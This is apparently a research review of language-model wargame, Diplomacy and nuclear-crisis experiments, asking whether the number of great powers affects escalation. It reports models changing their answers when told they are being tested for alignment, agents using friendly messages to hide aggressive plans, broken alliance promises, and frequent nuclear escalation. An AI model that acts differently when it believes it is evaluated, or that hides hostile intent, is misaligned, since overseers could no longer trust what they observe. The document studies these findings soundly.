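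| Model | Violent actions per run | Nuclear actions per run | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

A higher score does not always mean more violence. GPT-4 never attacked anyone from the neutral start, but it scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took many more actions in total, including about five times as many non-violent escalations, each of which added to its score.

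Military capacity rose with every model and in every scenario, although agents could disarm and would have gained political stability by doing so. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms-race dynamic. Deutsch and Singer expected arms races to be weaker among many powers than between two. The eight simulated nations armed steadily, but the simulation cannot test that expectation because it has no two-nation version for comparison. The rise alone also does not show that the nations were reacting to one another, since fixed grievances, as in Richardson's model, could have led them to arm.

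In one case, after a nation called Purple acquired nuclear weapons, the GPT-3.5 agent playing Red decided to build up its forces and cooperate with Orange and Green on defence. Despite having these possible allies, it also decided to launch a full nuclear attack on Purple rather than wait.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a similar simulation with six nations, 14 turns and 30 possible actions. It compares three models and three regions across 90 runs, but the number of nations is again fixed.

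### Two nuclear powers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied crises between two nuclear-armed superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne's 30 actions range from complete surrender (−95) through tactical nuclear use (450) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not these numbers. Occasionally, the program replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. Only that side knew the action was accidental.

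According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear use and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The next table shows how often each model reached these levels. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
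|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, after choosing extreme actions at 725 and 950. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear action, including threats and alerts, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

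GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with Chupilkin's finding that agents became more aggressive if they knew when the game would end.

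Waltz and Mearsheimer expected two rivals to judge each other more accurately than several would. Payne's agents predicted each other fairly well, with average errors of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, but this did not make them restrained. Predicting a rival accurately helps prevent fighting only if both sides would rather avoid it. When Claude played itself, both sides were highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

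Other states appear in Payne's scenarios only as allies who might lose confidence or rivals who are watching. One Claude agent justified a large escalation by arguing that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." In the game, these states can make a crisis worse by giving an agent a reason to stand firm, but they cannot mediate, join the other side or come to a victim's aid, any of which might calm it.

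### Why two-state and eight-state games cannot be compared

GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons from the neutral start in Rivera and colleagues' eight-state simulation, while nearly all of Payne's two-state games involved them. The two simulations also differ in almost every other respect, so this contrast doesn't show that two states are more dangerous than eight. Chupilkin, by comparison, found more war with three agents than with two.

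| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne |
|---|---|---|
| States | Eight | Two |
| Models | Five, released by 2023 | Three newer models |
| Opponents | Copies of the same model | Usually a different model |
| Starting point | Neutral, an invasion or a cyberattack | A crisis between nuclear rivals |
| Choices each turn | Up to three actions, plus messages | One action and a public signal |
| Length | 14 turns | Up to 40 turns, or a shorter deadline |
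| Main measure | Average daily score per nation | Highest level each side reached |

Any of these differences could affect how much the states escalate. In the First World War simulation, changing only the opening event took the same eight countries from war in every run to no war at all. Two separate simulations could easily differ as much even if the number of states had no effect.

The measures are not comparable either. In Payne's study, 32 of the 42 sides (76 per cent) used tactical nuclear weapons, but at least one side did so in 95 per cent of the games. If each side independently had a 76 per cent chance of using them, at least one would do so in 94 per cent of games with two sides and 99 per cent of games with three. A third player could therefore hardly raise the share of games with nuclear use, even if it made every agent more aggressive.

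Rivera and colleagues' score has the opposite limitation. It is an average per nation, so it would stay the same if more nations joined and all behaved as before. It can show whether nations become more aggressive in a larger group, but it doesn't measure the added danger of having more nations that might attack.

The number of agents also differs from the number of great powers. Serbia is one of the eight agents in the First World War simulation but was never a great power. Rivera and colleagues modelled their nations on real countries of different strengths, so an eight-agent game could represent a world with two or three poles.

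### Do the others combine against the strongest?

The board game Diplomacy is better suited to studying balancing, because alliances are central to it. Seven powers compete on a map of Europe for 34 supply centres, which support their armies and fleets. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that one player's gain is another's loss, but players still need coalitions to carry out their own plans or block those of others. A player wins by controlling a majority of the centres, as in Wagner's game, so the other powers have good reason to stop a leader before it reaches 18.

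In 2022 Meta introduced two programs that played Diplomacy well. Cicero negotiated in ordinary language, while Diplodocus played a version without messages, in which players have to infer one another's intentions from moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes an expert's account of a game in which Diplodocus entered an Austrian home centre early on, a move players would often take as an act of war.

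Both programs needed special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues built a system that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without it. In the main test, the model under study always played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Each tested model played 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. After negotiating, every power rated its relationship with each of the others from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally).

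This simulation comes closest of them all to testing balancing. A power's relations with the others typically worsened as it gained supply centres, except when the power was played by Claude Opus 4, the only exception among the models tested. Duffy and colleagues describe this decline both as the other powers thinking worse of the growing power and as the growing power increasingly seeing them as enemies. Only the first description matches balancing, since the second could simply mean that a strong player was choosing whom to attack next.

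Even if the other players turned against the leader, they may not have done so because it was strong. A power gains many of its centres by taking them from other players, who would resent the loss however strong that power was. Hostility also did not always stop the leader. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand constant attack, Devstral-Small won nine games in ten as France, up from three. A win requires a majority of the centres, which France could not have taken so often if the other powers had combined effectively.

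OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with other players while building a large military. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships lowered its score, because it tended not to take its allies' territory. To test this, they compared it with the model Kimi-K2 in games with and without messages. o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, where most models scored between 29 and 41. This fits their explanation. If they are right, the leader was restrained by its ties with other players, as Deutsch and Singer might expect, rather than by a coalition against it.

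Evidence on alliances from the First World War simulation is mixed. GPT-4 agents allied Britain with France and Russia with Serbia in all seven runs, but in one run Britain and France joined the stronger side, Germany and Austria-Hungary, against Russia and Serbia. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often failed to identify an enemy's enemy as a potential ally. The country profiles also described old quarrels, such as France's wish to recover Alsace-Lorraine, so even sensible alliances may have followed those grievances rather than calculations of strength.

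Training on Diplomacy may make agents better at forming coalitions. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained language-model agents on the game and used another language model to suggest how their play had changed. The suggested patterns include building alliances around a shared adversary and using friendly messages to hide aggressive plans. Such alliances would help states balance, but the deception would make them doubt their partners.

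### Leaving the cost to others

A coalition can also fail because its members break their promises to help, which is one form of buck-passing. Duffy and colleagues used one language model to identify the promises France made in eight games with each of four models, and another to check whether France kept them in its next orders. The table shows the share of promises broken.

| Model playing France | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support another's units |
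|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

All four models kept promises to leave others alone more often than promises to help them. If every power behaved this way, alliances would work mainly as non-aggression pacts and give a threatened state little protection.

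The broken promises may reflect a lack of skill rather than a wish to leave the effort to others. A power can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support another player it must give a precise order that matches that player's move. Duffy and colleagues found that models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong. To identify buck-passing, researchers would need to separate failed attempts to help from decisions not to try.

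*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) addresses the choice more directly, using a questionnaire that asks models whether a state should balance against a rising power, side with it, pass the buck or seek more power for itself. A model that recommends balancing in a questionnaire might still leave it to others in a game, where it would have to bear the burden itself.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) examines whether members of an alliance will resist pressure from their strongest member. In its simulation, six language models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, Canada, Russia and NATO for five rounds, as the United States tries to gain control of Greenland. In the paper's theory, a NATO member helps Denmark only if it expects enough others to do the same, because they share the cost. Suppose resistance costs 1 in total and is worth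 0.4 to each member that joins, and staying out is worth nothing. A member should then join if at least two others do, because its share of the cost is at most one third, which is less than 0.4.

This is closer to the stag hunt than to buck-passing. In Adl and Williams's formulas, a member that stays out gets none of the benefit of successful resistance, whereas a state that passes the buck hopes to be protected by others' efforts. The simulation also cannot show most NATO members leaving the task to one another, because a single agent plays the whole alliance.

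Escalatory actions fell from 22.2 to 16.1 per cent when Russia was instructed to act as a spoiler, although Adl and Williams had expected more escalation. They suggest that an obvious spoiler led the other players to show restraint and appeal to institutions. The data should be treated with some caution, because Adl and Williams classify 317 of the 2,572 English-language games as output from a mock program rather than from the models, and the number of observations implies that these games remained in the analysis. Russia was also one of six players in both versions, so the comparison shows the effect of changing a power's role, not of adding a power.

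## What language-model experiments can and cannot test

Theories of polarity rely on several mechanisms, each of which needs a different kind of experiment. The table lists the minimum requirements for testing each one.

| Mechanism | What the experiment must contain | Tested with language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a first strike | The same rules for different numbers of agents, and a count of individual attacks as well as wars | Yes, with two and three agents that could not communicate |
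| Miscalculation | Hidden strengths or intentions, forecasts recorded before each move, different numbers of agents | Partly: Payne recorded forecasts, but only between two states |
| Divided attention | A limit on what each agent can learn or do in a round, different numbers of rivals | No known test |
| Balancing | Unequal strength, named targets, bystanders that can join either side, different numbers of agents | Partly: Diplomacy has the first three, but always seven powers |
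| Buck-passing | A defence that is costly to join and also protects those who stay out, different numbers of agents | Partly: Diplomacy players broke promises to help, perhaps through lack of skill |
| Failed bargains | Terms to negotiate, known costs of war, the same dispute with two and three states | No known test |

A language model can read reports on seven rivals almost as easily as on one, so a test of divided attention would have to limit how much each agent can read. Each agent might receive 600 words of intelligence per round and choose how to divide them among its rivals, which averages 150 words per rival when there are four. Deutsch and Singer would expect fewer quarrels to escalate as rivals are added, while Waltz would expect agents to miss more preparations for attack, and both predictions could be right.

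Gallop's model would be easy to turn into a game because it makes exact predictions. In Gallop's first example, no bargain exists among the three states if the one left out of a war cannot join it, but a bargain does exist if that state can join. If three agents fought equally often in both versions, the lack of a bargain would not be the cause of their wars.

### Recalling an answer

Models learn from texts that include the theories under test and the history behind them, so they can repeat history rather than respond to their situation. This matters in wargames, which *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) defines as simulations of conflict in which the players' decisions affect later events. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier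 in the game.

A model can still recognize a famous game after the names are changed. GPT-5 justified an attack in Chupilkin's game as the "maximin" choice, the textbook term for the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction when the game's length was known. The models fought in every game with a known end, perhaps partly because they recognized a standard problem and recalled its solution.

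This objection applies less to the three-agent result. The prompt did not mention great powers or polarity, and the agents seldom produced explicit theories about three-player politics. So they were probably not repeating Mearsheimer, but they may have been repeating general advice about the prisoner's dilemma.

One remedy is to test models on new games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) uses a computer to generate two-player games, because results from a few standard games may not carry over to other settings. A newly generated game also has no published solution for a model to recall.

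Researchers could also choose payoffs for which the theory predicts more restraint among three agents than between two. In the first-strike game with numerical payoffs, three agents with a 90 per cent chance of another round need less trust in each rival to hold back than two agents with a 50 per cent chance. Agents that respond to incentives should therefore attack less in the three-agent version, while agents that merely associate a third player with danger should attack more.

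### Goals, wording and language

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The states avoided war in the first version and in the second, where Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, the instructions gave Red the goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

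League and Dawson suggest that the goals set by a game, rather than the models' dispositions, may explain the escalation in earlier studies. But they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players describe their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and they acknowledge that they do not know which difference mattered. In an earlier War on the Rocks essay, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blamed training texts that contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation.

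League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in a single scenario, with and without an assigned goal, and with either open-ended moves or moves chosen from a list. This would show whether the goal matters. It would not rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation, because a goal might lead to nuclear war only in a model that had learned from its training texts to pursue goals by force.

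Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) substantially reduced escalation in an existing wargame with two simple, non-technical changes. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the probability of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Half of the prompts also began with "You are tested for alignment with human values."

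That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. They did not consistently give more weight to civilian deaths. Chupilkin concludes that models respond to being told what an evaluation is about, but not that any model was being deceptive.

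The language used in an experiment can also affect the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) describes a way to isolate such effects by running the same invented crisis in English and Turkish.

Comparing two agents with three under the same wording removes only part of this problem. If each agent attacks independently with probability *p*, a third agent raises the chance of war by *p*(1 − *p*)², even if the other two behave as before. The increase is about 15 percentage points when *p* is one third, 8 points when it is 10 per cent and less than 1 point when it is 90 per cent. Wording that makes agents more or less aggressive therefore also changes how much a third agent appears to raise the chance of war.

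### Copies of one model

In most of these experiments, one model plays every side. League and Dawson compare running the same model repeatedly to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, because repetition makes the result more precise but no more accurate.

Chupilkin used four models, whose war rates in the two-agent games ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. Because the models differ so much, the 80 games give only a rough estimate of how often language models in general would fight, about as precise as one from five games each played by a different, randomly chosen model. The comparison between two agents and three is more reliable because it compares each model with itself.

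Using copies of one model also makes it harder to test miscalculation. In Waltz's account, statesmen misjudge one another partly because they have different experiences, information and habits of thought. Two copies of a model have the same training, so each may predict the other unusually well. A test of whether miscalculation grows with the number of players should therefore use different models and give them different information.

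### How much models differ

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured how much answers differ between models and how much each model's own answers vary. The benchmark is a joint project of the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about crisis escalation, arms control, preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to acquire them. Eight models advised the state facing each decision. The researchers varied the state and how the prompt framed the situation, and asked every question five times with the answer options in random order.

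In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for the model ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly in these scenarios. No pair differed significantly on whether to acquire nuclear weapons, which almost every answer opposed. How well one model's answers predict another's may therefore depend on the question.

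Models were also inconsistent when they answered the same escalation question five times.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

A consistent model is not necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

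Changing the name of the state affected the answers more than adding sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea but only 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. In a sample of answers that researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Such answers may be sensible, but adding a real country to a simulation then also adds information about it from the model's training. An experiment on the number of powers should use invented states, or rotate real names among the roles.

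Jensen and colleagues also checked whether the listed options left out answers the models would have preferred. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Experiments in which agents can only attack or do nothing rule out such offers and may therefore make peace look harder to keep than it is.

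NDM Bench cannot test theories of polarity directly, because each model answers a single question and no opponent responds. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) also warns against reading the results as a ranking of models.

### Reasons given and reasons at work

Chupilkin regards the agents' explanations as an advantage of language models over human subjects, but cautions that these explanations do not reveal the agents' thinking with certainty. Another reason for caution is that the prompt asks for an action, then a message, then the reasoning, so a model that follows this order explains its move after giving it. Chupilkin's later paper cites evidence that models' explanations can leave out things that influenced their answers.

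The explanations may still affect later moves, because each agent receives its own earlier reasons in the next round. After reading that it held back "to signal cooperation", an agent may hold back again to be consistent.

Researchers can test what caused a choice by changing the facts and seeing whether the choice changes, as Chupilkin's later experiment did. They could add a version of the three-agent game in which the third agent cannot attack. If fear of a second attacker explains the higher attack rate, the other two agents should behave as they do in the two-agent game. If they still attack more often, the cause is some other feature of the longer or more complicated prompt.

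### Models and human players

Early comparisons found that models and people behave differently in the same crisis. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 wargame of a US-China conflict, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Changing the scenario also changed the models' answers considerably. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations and found that the models' choices were close to people's in the basic rounds.

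These comparisons concern how people and models act in a given crisis, but for polarity it matters more whether both respond in the same way to an additional player. Suppose people attack 10 per cent of the time with one rival and 20 per cent with two, while models attack 50 and 60 per cent of the time. The models would be far too aggressive, but they would still show the correct effect of a second rival, an increase of 10 percentage points. If the models instead attacked 10 per cent of the time in both cases, they would match people perfectly with one rival but miss the effect of adding a second. Chupilkin did not run the game with human players, so nobody can yet make this comparison for it.

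Some writers doubt that any amount of matching would be enough. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that human players' grudges, preferences and forgetfulness help a game resemble real decisions. Cohen adds that professional wargames are usually more about how players reach decisions than about who wins. This is a strong objection to replacing experts in a wargame, but it matters less for an experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, because the theory being tested also leaves out grudges and forgetfulness.

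### Testing mechanisms or informing policy

Chupilkin does not claim that language models behave like states. The argument for the method is that researchers can change one feature at a time, run hundreds of games more cheaply than with human players, and publish the prompts and code for others to repeat. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that AI tools could also open wargaming to academics and ordinary citizens, who rarely have access to it. League and Dawson think critics should judge AI players against human players rather than against perfection, since no experiment can fully control human players' backgrounds and moods.

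If a theory predicts that a third player makes restraint harder under certain rules, a game played by language models under those rules can show whether some decision-makers respond that way. It can also reveal gaps in the argument, such as a failure to separate the effect of lower trust from the effect of having another possible attacker. It cannot show how often governments face the conditions that the rules describe.

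*Position* (Matlin, 2026) is much stricter about open-ended wargames, in which players can attempt almost anything. It argues that no such game that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case, meaning a documented argument for its safety that others can audit. Until a game has one, the paper says, it should be used to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions.

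Matlin's concern is largely with adjudication, which means deciding what happens after each move. When a language model adjudicates, its words determine both what the players try to do and what becomes true in the simulated world. A model that describes an ambiguous clash as a massacre can cause escalation that no player chose. Matlin also warns of "decision laundering" and a "failure of strategic imagination".

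These criticisms apply more to Rivera and colleagues' simulation, where a model described the consequences of each day's actions, than to Chupilkin's game, where a script compared two or three moves. More complicated games could use conventional software to determine outcomes. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), which does research for the US military, has worked on linking language models to AFSIM, an established military simulation tool.

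The two positions are therefore compatible on simple games. They conflict when someone uses a result about language models to recommend a policy, for example by citing the 81.3 per cent war rate as a reason to prevent the rise of a third power. In the paper's caveats, Chupilkin rules out that inference as firmly as Matlin does.

### Evidence about states and evidence about AI advisers

Language-model games can provide evidence about states or about AI systems that advise them. Behavior that makes a model bad at simulating a government may still be a useful finding about the model as an adviser. For example, a model that always has Napoleon invade Russia simulates a government poorly, but a government using that model to plan for a new crisis would need to know that it tends to repeat history.

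Governments are already trying out such systems. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes wargames in which intelligence officers use AI assistants to support their analysis and decisions. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game whose participants included both NATO defence attachés and an AI-powered adversary. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still influence the information and options those humans receive.

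Adding powers would affect the risk of war differently if several governments relied on the same model. Suppose three governments each receive advice to attack on 20 per cent of occasions and always follow it. If the advice is independent, at least one attacks on 49 per cent of occasions, but all three do so on fewer than 1 per cent. If a shared model gives all three identical advice, war breaks out on only 20 per cent of occasions, but all three attack whenever it does, so wars are rarer and larger.

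Actual advice would probably fall between these extremes. In the benchmark, models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and governments would give a model different instructions and information. Studying such advice requires realistic instructions and documents and a person who decides whether to take it, whereas a test of polarity needs rules simple enough to isolate the effect of the number of states.

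### A better experiment

A better test of polarity could keep Chupilkin's rule that the game ends with the first war but let each agent choose whom to attack. The other agents could then join either side or stay out, and each side's strength would determine its chance of winning. The experiment would vary four features:

- the number of agents: two, three, five or eight
- whether the agents are equally strong
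- whether they can exchange messages
- whether one model or several different models play.

These features produce 32 combinations. Playing each one 20 times with each of ten prompt wordings would take 6,400 games. If every game lasted ten rounds, the agents would make 288,000 moves, not counting decisions to join a war. That is practical, since Jensen and colleagues collected 380,560 responses.

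All ten wordings should keep the same rules and payoffs. Readers would need to know if the effect of a third agent appeared in only three of them, even if, as Chupilkin objects, there is no natural population of prompts to sample from and even small changes can alter the game. Some wordings should state whether payoffs accumulate over the rounds, because agents in the original game read the ranking both ways. Others could mention that the game is a test.

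Testing more models would help more than running more games. Chupilkin's estimate of the third agent's effect comes from only four models, so its margin of error for models in general is about 18 points either way. With 20 models that varied as much, it would be about 5 points. When different models play in the same game, researchers should assign them to roles at random, so that the most aggressive model does not always play the strongest state.

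Alliances should come in a second stage, because adding them at the start would make it hard to tell what caused any change. Agents could sign public defence pacts, with and without a penalty for breaking them. The researchers could also compare strengths of 40–35–25 with 60–25–15. They could do the same for games in which a defeated state disappears and games in which the last two states can coexist. Wagner's argument implies that bystanders should rescue a victim most reliably at 40–35–25, when their own survival depends on it. If they stay out just as often in that case, the agents are not looking ahead as his theory requires. A smaller version with human players would show whether people respond to the same changes.

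Researchers should write down what each theory predicts before they run the games. Waltz would expect agents' forecasts of one another's moves to become less accurate as the number of agents grows. Deutsch and Singer would expect each pair of agents to fight less often, so much less that the total number of fights falls even though there are more pairs.
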